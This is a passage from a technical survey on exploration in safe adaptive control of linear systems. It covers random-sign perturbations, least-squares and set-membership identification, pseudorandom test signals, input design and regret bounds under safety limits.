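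They also need an upper limit on X_j. With high probability, states and inputs stay below log³T in size, so X_j is at most 4j log¹²T. A quantity between 0 and M with average m must exceed m/2 with probability at least m/(2M), because otherwise its average would be too low. Here that probability is

p = 1/(32 log¹⁶T)

If the warm-up is long enough, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality for running totals then shows that X_j is this large in at least about pN/2 of the steps. The determinant is therefore at least of order N² divided by a power of log T. With N = T^(2/3), the error bound after the warm-up is of order T^(-1/3), up to powers of log T.

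The proviso is very demanding. It requires

T^(2/3) - log⁸T ≥ 4 log²T / p²

and the right side equals 4096 log³⁴T. For runs of any realistic length the condition fails, and it begins to hold only near T = 10¹³², where the warm-up alone would last about 10⁸⁸ steps. For T = 10,000, the warm-up has 464 steps, while the proof sets aside the first log⁸T steps, which would be 52 million. The powers of log T hidden in the final error limit multiply to more than 10²⁰ at that length.

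Most of this excess comes from the generous limit on states and inputs. At T = 10,000, log³T is 781, but in the running example the state cannot exceed 1.04 during a warm-up with δ = 0.25. p depends on the fourth power of the limit, which magnifies the exaggeration. Using the example's actual ranges and variances in the same argument reduces the required warm-up to roughly ten million steps. Schiffer and Janson wanted to establish how regret grows with T, and powers of log T do not matter for that purpose.

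So their theorem describes what happens as runs become very long, and the variance formulas are a better guide to what a warm-up of realistic length achieves. Safety does not depend on the sample-size condition, because the learner can check the computed error limit before relying on it. If the limit is too wide, the baseline can keep running.

### Data from nonlinear and changing controllers

Safe controllers are often nonlinear even when the system is linear, because they act differently near the limits. Some also change as the learner's model improves. Several of the researchers behind the 2021 adaptive algorithm examined whether random pushes still work in these cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Non-asymptotic System Identification for Linear Systems with Nonlinear Policies*, allow the controller to be any function of the present state and the history, as long as states and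 inputs remain bounded. For a system with n states and m inputs, they prove that the least-squares error is at most of order

√(n + m) / (δ√N)

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the noise and on the range of the states and inputs. The dependence on N, δ and the dimensions is the same as the known one for linear controllers.

The proof uses a *small-ball condition*, which requires that no weighted sum of state and input stays close to zero. For any weights λ₁ and λ₂ whose squares add up to 1, the absolute value of λ₁x + λ₂u must exceed some fixed positive threshold with at least some fixed positive probability at every step, whatever happened before. The pure baseline violates this condition because it always makes x + u zero.

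With pushes, the noise in the state provides the variation if λ₂ is very small, because the bounded input then hardly affects the sum. If λ₂ is larger, the push provides it. However complicated the controller is, it must choose its own part of the input before a coin toss sets the sign of the push, and it cannot predict the toss. The push therefore has an even chance of having the same sign as the rest of the sum, so the sum is at least |λ₂|δ in size with probability at least one half.

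Li and colleagues tested the method with random signs on a one-state system with a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, which is unstable without control. The noise was uniform between -1 and 1, and both state and input had to stay between -10 and 10. The controller used a robust form of model predictive control, with limits tightened to leave room for the pushes. Over 15 repetitions, the estimation error fell as the record grew. It tended to be smaller with larger pushes, but pushes that were too large left the controller with no safe plan. The error was also smaller when the controller had to follow a slowly moving target, because this moved the state through a wider range.

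These results agree with the theorem, but the experiment is small, and the learner was given the ranges of a (1.0 to 1.2) and b (0.9 to 1.1). The learner moved any estimate outside the square formed by these ranges to the nearest point in it. The true values are at a corner of the square, so this correction probably removed a good part of the error.

The theorem's constants are also large. The table compares how long a warm-up with δ = 0.25 must last in the running example for each calculation to give errors of at most 0.1 in a and b.

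| Calculation | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Large-sample formula, two standard errors | About 800 |
| Error limit that Schiffer and Janson compute from the data | About 38,000 |
| Theorem of Li and colleagues (2023), with probability 97% | About 10¹⁶ |
| Advance guarantee of Schiffer and Janson, with δ = 1/log T | More than 10⁸⁸ |

The limit computed from the data holds with near certainty instead of 95% confidence, which explains much of the gap between the first two rows. The numbers in the rows below are much larger because they come from inequalities that must hold for every controller and every kind of noise the theorems allow.

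Nonlinear dynamics are harder to handle than nonlinear controllers. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which the next state is a weighted sum of known nonlinear functions with unknown weights. It proves that random perturbations around a smooth controller give errors of order 1/√N if the functions are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness that polynomials and sines have. But its assumptions exclude perturbations that take only a few separate values, so the theorem does not cover random signs. For example, if the input u is just δφ, then u² always equals δ², and the data cannot separate an effect of u² from a constant. Linear dynamics avoid this problem because two input levels are enough to determine a straight line.

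### Ruling out models when the noise is bounded

Least squares makes no use of the fact that the noise in the running example never exceeds 0.5. *Set-membership estimation* does. It keeps every model that could have produced the data with noise inside the bound and discards the rest. After each step, a model (a, b) survives only if

|x(t+1) - a x(t) - b u(t)| ≤ 0.5

The surviving models form the *feasible set*. This set always contains the true model and can only shrink as data arrive (*Achieving $\widetilde{O}(1/\epsilon)$ Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises*, 2026). It can therefore serve directly as the uncertainty set for a safe controller.

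Each observation confines the model to a strip in the plane of a and b. Under the baseline alone, all the strips run parallel to the diagonal, so their intersection stays unbounded. Least squares fails in the same way. The random pushes tilt the strips. Suppose the state is 0.3, a positive push makes the input -0.05, and the noise is 0.48. The true model predicts 0.245, so the next state is 0.725. The model (0.8, 0.4), which fits baseline data equally well, predicts 0.22 and would need noise of 0.505. This exceeds the noise bound, so this one step rules that model out permanently.

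A model whose a and b are both off by h mispredicts each step by hδ. If the noise is uniform with total width 1, each step eliminates that model with probability hδ. After N steps, the feasible set extends on average about 1/(Nδ) from the truth in each direction along the diagonal. For δ = 0.25 and N = 1,000, this is 0.004, compared with a standard error of 0.037 for least squares. The full set is somewhat larger because a - b is also uncertain, but the advantage over least squares is considerable and grows with N.

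Zeng, Yu and Ozay (2025), in *System Identification Under Bounded Noise*, show that this difference between the methods is real. For stable linear systems without inputs, they prove that when the noise is bounded, no estimator can improve on an error of order 1/N, and the error of least squares remains of order 1/√N. They credit Li, Yu and others (2024) with showing that set membership achieves the faster rate. This rate is possible because, with bounded noise, a single observation can rule out a model with error h, and the chance of having seen such an observation grows in proportion to Nh. With Gaussian noise, any model could have produced any observation, so the evidence against that model builds up only in proportion to Nh².

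Least squares can still be the more accurate of the two on short records, so Zeng and colleagues tried two combinations. One moves the least-squares estimate to the nearest point in the feasible set, and the other minimises the squared errors within that set. In a simulation with four state variables and uniform noise, both were as accurate as least squares on short records and improved at the faster rate on long ones. Uniform noise is a favourable test because it often comes close to its bound. If the noise rarely comes close, decisive observations are rare and the feasible set shrinks more slowly.

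Later work extends the approach to some nonlinear systems. The 2026 paper on bilinear systems, in which the input also multiplies the state, obtains an error of order 1/N up to logarithmic factors. Musavi and colleagues prove convergence rates for set membership on the systems they study.

The main weakness of set membership is that it needs an accurate noise bound. In the running example, an engineer who assumed a bound of 0.525 instead of 0.5 could never eliminate any model on the diagonal of the original square. Those models are off by at most 0.1, so a push of 0.25 makes them mispredict by at most 0.025, which is within the extra margin. A bound that is too small is worse. With a bound of 0.49, the noise exceeds the bound in 2% of steps, so the learner would probably discard the true model within about 50 steps. In practice, the noise bound is rarely known to within a few percent, and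 least squares does not need one.

In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) replace the limit on each noise value with a limit on the sample covariance of the noise, which can hold with high probability even if the noise has no maximum. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability after a finite number of steps, and an engineer can use it directly to design a robust controller. Prior knowledge can narrow such sets further. In *Unifying Direct and Indirect Learning for Safe Control of Linear Systems*, Modares, Ghiasi and colleagues (2025) keep only the closed-loop systems that agree with both the data and what the engineer already knows, then look for one controller that is safe for all of them.

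## Why use random signs rather than other test signals?

The safety limits cap the size of every push at δ, so a good test signal has to give as much information as possible within that cap. If the pushes have mean zero and are independent from step to step, the information depends only on their variance. After N steps, the error in b has variance σ²/(Nv), where v is the variance of a push.

Among zero-mean pushes between -δ and δ, a random sign push has the largest possible variance. The square of each push is at most δ², so the average square is too. The average reaches δ² only if every push is either -δ or δ, and a mean of zero then requires each value half the time.

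The table compares four kinds of test signal that never exceed δ. The *crest factor* is a signal's peak divided by its root mean square, so the lowest possible value is 1.

| Distribution of each push | Variance | Crest factor | Steps needed for the same accuracy in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign | δ² | 1 | 1,000 |
| -δ, 0 or δ, equally likely | 0.67δ² | 1.22 | 1,500 |
| Uniform between -δ and δ | 0.33δ² | 1.73 | 3,000 |
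| Gaussian, redrawn if beyond three standard deviations | 0.11δ² | 3.04 | About 9,200 |

A true Gaussian has no maximum and would eventually exceed any δ, so the last row uses a truncated one. Planning the pushes in advance does not improve the estimate of b either. In the running example, random signs already give least squares a variance of σ²/(Nδ²) for b in a long warm-up, and no sequence of pushes within the limits gives a lower variance.

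This advantage exists because safety limits the signal's peak. If the limit were on average power, an engineer could scale all four signals to the same variance, and they would be equally informative. Similarly, *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proves that white noise of any constant, non-zero amplitude gives persistent excitation on average, whatever planned input it is added to. The proof does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

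### Repeatable coin tosses

Engineers often replace the coin tosses with a *pseudorandom binary sequence*, which looks random but follows a fixed rule. The most common kind is the *maximum length sequence*. It comes from a *shift register*, a row of memory cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the register outputs the bit at one end, shifts the others by one cell and computes a new bit for the empty cell.

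With three cells, the rule can be that the new bit is 1 if the bits two and three places back differ, and 0 if they are equal. Starting from 1, 0, 0, this gives

1 0 0 1 0 1 1

and then repeats. The engineer applies +δ for each 1 and -δ for each 0. Every pattern of three bits except 000 appears once per cycle. The register must avoid 000 because it would then produce zeros forever. With n cells and a suitable rule, the cycle lasts 2ⁿ - 1 steps, or 1,023 steps for ten cells.

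If we multiply the ten-cell sequence by a shifted copy of itself, the products average -δ²/1,023 over a cycle. For 1,023 coin tosses, the same average is typically about 3% of δ² in either direction. A signal uncorrelated with its own past has equal power at all frequencies, so the sequence, which is almost uncorrelated, has a nearly flat spectrum. The exception is its constant component, which is close to zero because the number of 1s in each cycle exceeds the number of 0s by only one.

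*Perturbation Signal Design* (Barker, Rivera and colleagues, 2006) reports that engineers used random signals that approximated white noise until the 1960s. Pseudorandom signals then replaced them, partly because an engineer can design the exact signal before the experiment. Repeating the signal also helps separate the system's response from the noise. Once the system has settled, its response is the same in every cycle and only the noise differs, so averaging over cycles reduces the noise, and the differences between cycles measure it.

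A further refinement is to reverse the sign of every second value. This doubles the length of the cycle, and the second half becomes the first half with all signs reversed. Reversing the input also reverses a linear response but leaves the effect of a squared term unchanged. Subtracting one half of the response from the other therefore removes the squared effect.

*System Identification with MLS*, a set of slides on measuring a system's response to a pulse, shows how much a low crest factor can help. A maximum length sequence lasting 0.7 seconds, at 48,000 values per second, improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 45 decibels. Repeated single pulses would take nine hours to achieve the same improvement.

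For the warm-up, a fixed sequence has a smaller advantage over coin tosses, because least squares already accounts for the pushes that actually occurred and the noise w limits its accuracy in both cases. A fixed sequence is also predictable, so proofs that rely on a fresh toss at every step do not directly cover it. Both are easy to try, since the MathWorks input generator offers random binary, random Gaussian and pseudorandom binary signals.

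### Estimation by correlation

Independent signs also allow an estimate that is simpler than least squares and works even if the disturbances are not random. Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2019), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, use it for systems whose disturbances an adversary may choose. They assume only that the disturbances are bounded and fixed before the run starts, and that the learner knows a controller that stabilises the system. The learner adds a random sign to each input from that controller, as in the warm-up.

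In the running example, the method multiplies each next state by the sign that preceded it:

φ(t) x(t+1) = (a - b) φ(t) x(t) + bδ + φ(t) w(t)

The middle term is exactly bδ because φ² is always 1, and the other two average to zero because the coin tosses are independent. Dividing the average product by δ therefore gives b. The same calculation with the state one step later, x(t+2), gives (a - b)b. In the true system these two numbers are 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing the second by the first gives a - b = 0.4, and adding b gives a = 0.9.

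With several states, the averages give the matrices B, A'B, A'²B and so on, where A' describes the system under the baseline. Hazan and colleagues then solve a set of linear equations for A'. This works if the pushes can move the state in every direction.

Least squares can fail when the disturbance is constant. With a disturbance of 0.3 and δ = 0.25, the state settles around 0.5. The least-squares fit includes this persistence in the dynamics, so it gives a - b as about 0.96 instead of 0.4, and more data do not correct the error. The correlation estimate remains right because the constant disturbance is as likely to follow a positive sign as a negative one. Adding a constant term to the least-squares model would fix this case, but not every pattern an adversary could choose.

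When the noise is random, the correlation estimate of a is less accurate than least squares. After 1,000 steps with δ = 0.25, its standard error is 0.091, compared with 0.045 for least squares. It needs about four times as many steps for the same accuracy because it does not remove the part of the next state that the present state predicts.

Hazan and colleagues suggest that the disturbances can also represent departures from linearity. But their proof requires disturbances that do not depend on the inputs, which excludes many such departures, such as a motor responding less to large commands. They explore for on the order of T^(2/3) steps and prove regret of the same order. Their pushes have size 1, or the size of the largest disturbance, and no safe region limits them. At least two later papers, *Non-Stochastic Control with Bandit Feedback* (2020) and *Non-stationary Online Learning with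 Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021), reuse the procedure as a first phase.

### Weaknesses of two-level signals

Two-level pushes alone cannot separate the effect of a squared input from a constant, but in the warm-up the baseline partly solves this problem. The full input, -x + δφ, takes many values as the state moves, so its square varies. This variation is small if the baseline keeps the state close to zero. Adding a third level, such as zero, solves the problem directly, but learning b then takes 1.5 times as many steps.

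*System Identification with MLS* warns that maximum length sequences are very sensitive to nonlinear distortion. Barker and colleagues point out that some useful designs are impossible with two levels. For example, to reduce nonlinear effects, an engineer may want a signal with no power at any multiple of two or three times the lowest frequency, which is possible with three levels but not with two.

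Fast switching may wear out a valve or gearbox sooner. Independent random signs reverse the push on half of all steps, and each reversal changes the command by 2δ. Barker and colleagues describe "plant-friendly" designs, which keep both the input and the output within set limits throughout the test.

Much of the power in fast switching also has little effect on the state. In the running example, a push of 0.25 that never changes sign eventually moves the state by 0.208, but one that reverses at every step moves it by only 0.089. Independent signs spread their power evenly over slow and fast changes, although the system responds mainly to the slow ones. Barker and colleagues describe a remedy that still uses two levels, in which a computer chooses the switching times so that most of the power falls in a chosen range of frequencies.

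### Designing the input for the system

*Optimal input design* chooses the whole input to make the information matrix as large as possible in the directions that matter. But the best input depends on the dynamics, which the learner does not yet know. The learner can design for the worst case over the uncertainty set, or alternate between estimating the model and redesigning the input.

Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, take the second approach. Their algorithm applies Gaussian noise for the first 100 steps and estimates the dynamics. It then computes the combination of sine waves that would best reveal the least certain direction if the estimate were right. It applies these waves with some noise added, in rounds that triple in length each time.

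Slow sine waves can beat noise because their effects build up. If a fraction λ of the state carries over to the next step, a very slow wave produces (1 + λ)/(1 - λ) times as much variance in the state as white noise of the same power. This ratio is 19 for λ = 0.9 but only 1.5 for λ = 0.2. In the running example, λ is 0.4 under the baseline, so the ratio is 2.3. With d state variables that each carry over a fraction 1 - 1/d, Wagenmaker and Jamieson prove that even the best Gaussian noise needs on the order of d times as many steps as the designed input.

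They simulated systems with four to six state variables, 50 or 100 times each, and learning was much faster with the designed inputs than with noise. The algorithm did best when, after the opening phase, it put all its power into the sine waves. The advantage over noise was much smaller with a single input, which leaves no choice of direction, and almost disappeared when the largest λ was 0.2.

These comparisons cap average power, which favors sine waves more than a safety limit on the peak would. A sine wave with peak δ has variance δ²/2, half that of random signs with the same peak. In the running example, this reduces the sine wave's advantage from a factor of 2.3 to 1.17. For a system with λ = 0.9, a slow sine wave would still be more than nine times as effective as random signs at moving the state.

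### Learning only what the controller needs

The learner can save more effort by choosing inputs to suit the model's purpose. In *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) design inputs to reduce the final controller's excess loss, giving little weight to errors that hardly affect the controller. In one example with d state variables, their method reduces this loss by a factor of order d compared with designs that try to learn every parameter well, and by a factor of order d² compared with the best Gaussian noise. Their simulations, with 60,000 steps and at least 50 runs per data point, showed the same pattern.

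In the running example, the best gain K depends almost entirely on a. An error of 0.01 in a changes K by about 0.014, while the same error in b changes it by less than 0.001. A simple design takes advantage of this by keeping the previous sign with probability 0.9 instead of one half, so each sign lasts ten steps on average. A longer push moves the state further and partly cancels the baseline's response to that movement. The state then varies more and the input less, which makes the effect of a easier to see.

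With δ = 0.25, this change reduces the variance of the estimated gain by about 30%, so 700 steps give about the same accuracy as 1,000 did before. The variance of b rises by 19%, which hardly matters for control. The pushes are just as safe, because the safety check in this example covers every sequence of pushes up to δ. They are still unpredictable, although less so than fresh tosses. The main risk is that real disturbances, such as the weather outside a heated room, often change slowly too, and slow pushes are harder to distinguish from them.

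### When design is worth the effort

*High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) studies when designing inputs is worth the effort for a learner who must find the true model in a finite list of candidates. It shows that design helps most when the candidates differ in only a few directions, because random noise spreads its power over all directions. If only one of d + 1 inputs can distinguish the candidates, noise puts only 1/(d + 1) of its power into that input. If the candidates differ in every direction, noise is already close to the best choice.

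They tested this in 100 simulated runs of 75 steps, on a system with three state variables and two inputs. When the four candidate models differed in only a few entries, the designed inputs identified the true model much faster than Gaussian noise. When the true model was compared with 20 random alternatives, the designed inputs still did better, but by much less. The penalty for spreading power also depends on the overall power limit. If each input has its own limit, random signs can drive every input at its full limit, unless the inputs share one safety margin.

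Researchers are still developing ways to design inputs, but some of these methods do not suit a system that has to keep running. *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) derives the smallest number of steps that any zero-mean input needs and gives an algorithm that matches it, but the proof for the algorithm assumes that the learner can reset the state. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) uses prior knowledge to fix the whole input in advance, which in many cases needs less data than designs based on persistent excitation. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) notes that choosing each input based on the data so far is often even more efficient.

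### Directed exploration without random pushes

Another approach is to adjust the controller for uncertainty. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a bonus from the cost of states and inputs in directions where the information matrix is small. The resulting controller explores those directions because the bonus lowers their cost. As data accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the controller approaches the one for the original cost. The method adds no random noise to the input, and the modified problem usually has the same form as the linear quadratic regulator, so it is quick to solve.

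Bartos and colleagues compared this method with four others, including naive exploration, which uses certainty equivalence and adds random noise to the input. They tuned all five methods, then ran each for 200 steps on 40 random noise sequences, using simulated models of an aircraft's pitch angle and a drone. All five had comparable regret, and the new method had the lowest median on both models. Two of the other directed methods took about ten times as long per controller update as the new method or naive exploration.

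This is modest evidence for directed exploration. Naive exploration performed almost as well on both models and took equally little computation. Both methods have regret of order √T, up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. The experiments also had no safe region. If there were one, the bonus could draw the controller towards its limits, whereas a random push has a fixed maximum amplitude that the engineer can check in advance.

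## How large should the perturbations be, and how long should they last?

In the running example, a perturbation of size δ directly adds δ² to the average of u². It also moves the state, which adds about 0.298δ² to the average of x². The baseline responds to that movement, which adds about another 0.298δ² to the average of u². These increases total about 1.595δ² per step.

The standard error of b depends on the number of steps N and the amplitude δ only through Nδ², which has to reach 833 to bring the standard error down to 0.01. This takes 13,333 steps at δ = 0.25, the largest amplitude that is safe for every model in the square, and 1,302 steps at δ = 0.8, the limit for a learner that already knew the dynamics. The pushes add the same cost at both amplitudes, because their cost also depends only on Nδ².

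| Amplitude δ | Steps needed | Cost of the pushes | Cost of using the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83,333 | 1,329 | 1,787 | 3,117 |
| 0.25 | 13,333 | 1,329 | 286 | 1,615 |
| 0.80 | 1,302 | 1,329 | 28 | 1,357 |

The fourth column shows the baseline's excess cost over the best linear gain, which is 0.021 per step. Larger perturbations shorten the warm-up, so this excess accumulates over fewer steps. To reach a given accuracy in b, the learner should therefore use the largest perturbations that the safety limits allow.

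Dean and colleagues prove an error bound for systems with several states and inputs. Apart from logarithms, this bound also depends on δ and N only through Nδ².

### How much accuracy is worth buying

Reaching a standard error of 0.01 is not worthwhile in a short run. Even the smallest loss in the table is more than six times the 214 that the learner would lose by staying with the baseline for 10,000 steps. The right accuracy depends on how much the learner would later lose from the remaining errors.

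The cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so a gain that differs from the best one by a small amount d adds only about 0.195d² per step. Combining this with the variance formulas for a and b gives an average loss of about 0.76/N per step after a warm-up of N steps at δ = 0.25. The warm-up itself costs 0.121 per step, of which 0.100 comes from the pushes. Over a run of T steps, the expected regret is then about

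0.121N + 0.76(T - N)/N

This is smallest when N is about 2.5√T. For T = 10,000, the best warm-up lasts 250 steps and the regret is about 60, half from the warm-up and half from the errors that remain. The table shows the same calculation for other amplitudes.

| Amplitude δ | Best warm-up for T = 10,000 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,190 steps | 99 |
| 0.10 | 940 steps | 67 |
| 0.20 | 350 steps | 58 |
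| 0.25 | 250 steps | 60 |
| 0.80 | 39 steps | 82 |

The strongest warm-up is no longer the best. At δ = 0.8 each perturbation adds so much loss that the best warm-up lasts only 39 steps, which is too short to learn much from the noise about a - b, which the gain also depends on. The best amplitude is about 0.2, so the learner loses nothing here by staying within the safety limit of 0.25. These figures come from large-sample formulas, which are rough for the shortest warm-ups, and they assume that the learner never updates the estimate after the warm-up.

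They also leave out what the learner knew at the start. Suppose a learner skipped the warm-up, used the best gain for the centre of the square, and corrected the rare inputs that some model in the square would make unsafe. Averaged over the square, this learner would lose about 16 in 10,000 steps, much less than the loss from a warm-up. If the true model were at the corner (1.0, 0.4), the learner would lose about 109, against about 77 with a warm-up. In a run of this length, a warm-up therefore mainly protects against a bad corner. On average, it reduces the total loss only in runs of more than about 100,000 steps, because the loss from a fixed guess grows in proportion to T, while the regret with the best warm-up grows like √T.

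Sometimes the learner needs a minimum accuracy before any better controller is available. In the double-integrator simulation of Dean and colleagues, their robust version of the best controller did not exist when the model errors were 0.05 or more, and it was close to optimal once they were 0.03 or less. Reaching 0.03 takes almost three times as much data as reaching 0.05. A warm-up that stops just short of such a threshold uses almost as much data as one that crosses it, but brings little benefit.

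### Least costly identification

The system identification literature studies the same trade-off. As Bombois and colleagues describe it, earlier work on experiments for control usually fixed the total power of the input and looked for the signal that minimised the harmful part of the model error. In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) instead fix the control performance that the model must deliver and minimise the duration of the experiment, the loss of performance that the added signal causes, or a combination of the two. Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof, in *Least disturbing closed-loop identification experiment for control*, study experiments with the controller running, as in the warm-up.

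In the running example, the two formulations lead to the same experiments. At δ = 0.2, the cost of the warm-up multiplied by the later loss per step is about 0.089, however long the warm-up lasts. A later loss of 0.001 per step therefore corresponds to a warm-up cost of about 89, whether the engineer sets a limit on the loss or on the cost. Regret is the warm-up cost plus the later loss per step multiplied by the number of steps that remain, so minimising it picks one combination of warm-up cost and later loss. A performance requirement is easier to state when nobody knows how long the controller will stay in use.

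*Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods* (2014) requires the region that contains the true model with high probability to fit inside the set of models that lead to acceptable control. The method picks the input with the lowest power, energy or duration that meets this requirement and keeps the signals within their limits during the experiment.

Like other optimal input designs, these calculations require the true values of a and b, from which the figures 1.595 and 0.195 were calculated. *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) examines the usual remedy of recomputing the design as the estimates improve. Forgione (2013) points to another limitation, that both the classical and the least costly formulations separate identification and normal operation into different phases.

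### How the duration grows with the length of the run

Leaving out the constants shows how N should grow with T. A warm-up of N steps costs an amount proportional to N and leaves an error proportional to 1/√N. If the later loss per step is proportional to the square of the error, the regret behaves like

N + T/N

which is smallest at N = √T, where it equals 2√T. If the loss is proportional to the error itself, the regret behaves like

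N + T/√N

Setting the derivative, 1 - T/(2N^(3/2)), to zero gives N = (T/2)^(2/3) and a total of 3(T/2)^(2/3). For a run of a million steps, the totals are 2,000 in the first case and about 18,900 in the second.

The loss grows with the square of the estimation error when no limit interferes with the best controller. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove this for linear systems of any dimension, provided some controller can stabilise them. With noise of variance 1, the loss from using the best gain for the estimated model is at most 142P⁸ times the sum of the squared errors, where P is the quantity from the linear quadratic regulator formula. The bound holds only when the errors are below 1/(54P⁵), which is about 0.0004 in the running example. The bound's constant there is about 59,000, while the true constant is about 5. The theorem therefore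 shows how the loss scales, but its constants are too loose for choosing N.

Safety limits can make the loss proportional to the error. Suppose the safe region in the running example were |x| ≤ 1. From x = 1, the worst next state is 0.9 - 0.5K + 0.5, so a constant gain is safe only if K is at least 0.8. The best unrestricted gain, 0.624, is therefore unsafe. The best safe gain is 0.8, at the edge of the permitted range, where the cost curve slopes. A learner who knows a and b only to within ε has to raise the gain by about 3.6ε to be safe under every remaining model, which adds a loss of about 0.2ε per step. For an error of 0.01, the loss is about 0.002 per step, roughly fifty times the loss when the limits do not bind.

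These rates show how N should grow, but the constants depend on the system. For T = 10,000, Schiffer and Janson's two schedules both use pushes of 0.11, one for 464 steps and the other for 100. In the running example, they would leave standard errors in b of about 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. Both are larger than the initial uncertainty, since the learner already knew b to within 0.1.

### Stopping the pushes or letting them fade

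A learner can also perturb its inputs throughout the run, with smaller perturbations over time, instead of using a warm-up. Simchowitz and Foster analyse this approach without safety limits. Their learner starts with a known stabilising controller and works in epochs that double in length. After an initial period, it estimates the dynamics at each new epoch, computes the best controller for the estimate, and adds Gaussian noise to its inputs. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the epoch's length, so an epoch four times as long has half the variance.

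To see where this schedule comes from, suppose pushes of size δ continue for all T steps. They leave an error of order 1/(δ√T). When no limit binds, the pushes cost about δ² per step and the error costs its square, so the regret is of order

T(δ² + 1/(δ²T))

The best choice is δ = T^(-1/4), and the regret is of order √T, the same rate as for a warm-up that stops.

When the limits bind, Li and colleagues explain, the controller has to keep a distance from them proportional to δ for as long as the pushes continue. Each step therefore adds about δ to the regret, plus an amount proportional to the error. The regret becomes T(δ + 1/(δ√T)), and the best choice is again δ = T^(-1/4), but the total is now of order T^(3/4). This is why each round of their algorithm ends with a phase without pushes, in which the controller can move closer to the limits.

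| | Limits do not bind | Limits bind |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes stop after the warm-up | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Pushes continue and fade | √T | T^(3/4) |

Stopping also leads to a somewhat smaller loss in the first column if the learner knows T, because it can use what it learns at the start throughout the run. In the simplified calculation that gave 2√T for a warm-up, the best steadily fading schedule gives 2√2 √T, about 41% more. But the learner can follow the fading schedule without knowing T.

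### Why regret cannot grow more slowly than √T

Simchowitz and Foster prove that regret cannot grow only like a power of log T when the dynamics are unknown, even without safety limits. Some researchers had hoped it could, because the cost is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, and many simpler learning problems with this property allow logarithmic regret.

Their argument uses the same ambiguity that makes baseline data uninformative. In the running example, a rival model (0.9 + 0.624h, 0.5 + h) behaves exactly like the true model under the true model's best gain, 0.624, so a learner who always uses that gain never finds out which model is right. But the rival's best gain is higher by about 0.82h, so if the rival were right, using 0.624 would worsen performance by an amount proportional to h² at every step.

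To tell the two models apart, the learner has to deviate from the best gain or add perturbations. The squared deviations, summed over the run, must be of order 1/h², and they add roughly the same amount to the regret. The learner's regret is therefore about 1/h² on the true system if it deviates enough, or about Th² on the rival model if it does not. Both are of order √T when h² = 1/√T, which gives h = 0.1 for T = 10,000. The argument fails if the best controller brings the state to exactly zero before noise is added, because nearby models then have almost the same best gain.

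For d_x states and d_u inputs, Simchowitz and Foster show that the lowest achievable regret is of order √(d_u² d_x T), up to logarithms. Their fading-noise algorithm achieves it, which is why they call naive exploration optimal. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, and doubling the number of states raises it by 41%. The algorithm can learn most combinations of the parameters from the system's own noise, without added perturbations, and learning those adds only a term of order d_x² log T to the regret.

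A problem with very loose safety limits is effectively unconstrained, so Schiffer and Janson conclude that no method can guarantee a better rate than √T for constrained systems in general.

### What researchers have proved under safety limits

The table compares the main results, ignoring logarithms.

| Result | Regret | Benchmark | States and inputs | Noise | Safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
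| Dean and colleagues | No regret theorem; T^(2/3) by later accounts | Best safe linear controller | Several | Bounded | States and inputs, for every noise sequence |
| Li and colleagues | T^(2/3) | Best safe constant gain | Several | Bounded | States and inputs, for every noise sequence |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024, general theorem | T^(2/3) | Best of a chosen class of safe controllers, possibly nonlinear | One of each | Thin tails | Expected state |
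| Schiffer and Janson, 2024, large noise | √T | The same | One of each | Thin tails, often large enough to span the limits | Expected state |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | √T | Best truncated linear controller | One of each | Thin tails | Expected state |
| Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026 | √T | Best linear controller under the same limits | Several | Gaussian | States and inputs, with a minimum probability at each step |
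| Simchowitz and Foster | √T | Best constant gain | Several | Gaussian | None |

Dean and colleagues bound the cost of the controller designed after the learning phase. The bound is proportional to the model error when that error is small enough that the limits don't matter. Choosing the best length for the learning phase then gives T^(2/3), by the calculation above.

The 2024 proof by Schiffer and Janson uses the same calculation. Reducing the error to ν takes about 1/ν² warm-up steps, which add about 1/ν² to the regret. Using an imperfect model afterwards adds up to Tν, as does adjusting inputs to keep them safe. Chance differences between actual and expected cost add √T. The sum, √T + Tν + 1/ν², is smallest at ν = T^(-1/3).

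The strength of a regret rate depends on the benchmark. Schiffer and Janson's *truncated linear controller* applies -Kx unless that would carry the expected state past a limit, in which case it brings the expected state exactly to the limit. With unbounded noise, the only constant gain that always keeps the expected state within the limits is K = a/b. In the running example, this gain is 1.8 and has a cost of 0.353 per step, compared with 0.177 for the best unrestricted gain. Measured against K = a/b, an algorithm could have a regret of nearly -1,800 over 10,000 steps. Low regret against truncated controllers is therefore a stronger result than low regret against constant gains that always meet the limits.

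Their 2025 algorithm achieves a total loss of order √T with a warm-up of √T steps, which leaves an error of order T^(-1/4). If the limits rarely matter, the loss per step is roughly the square of this error, which adds up to √T over the run. Schiffer and Janson show that safety corrections are then needed with probability of order T^(-1/4) at each step, and that each adds about T^(-1/4) to the loss, so these also add up to √T. If the limits matter often, the corrections make the data informative, and the error keeps falling like 1/√t. Even a loss proportional to the error then adds up to only about 2√T, rather than the T^(2/3) calculated on the assumption that learning stops after the warm-up.

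### Reaching √T in several dimensions

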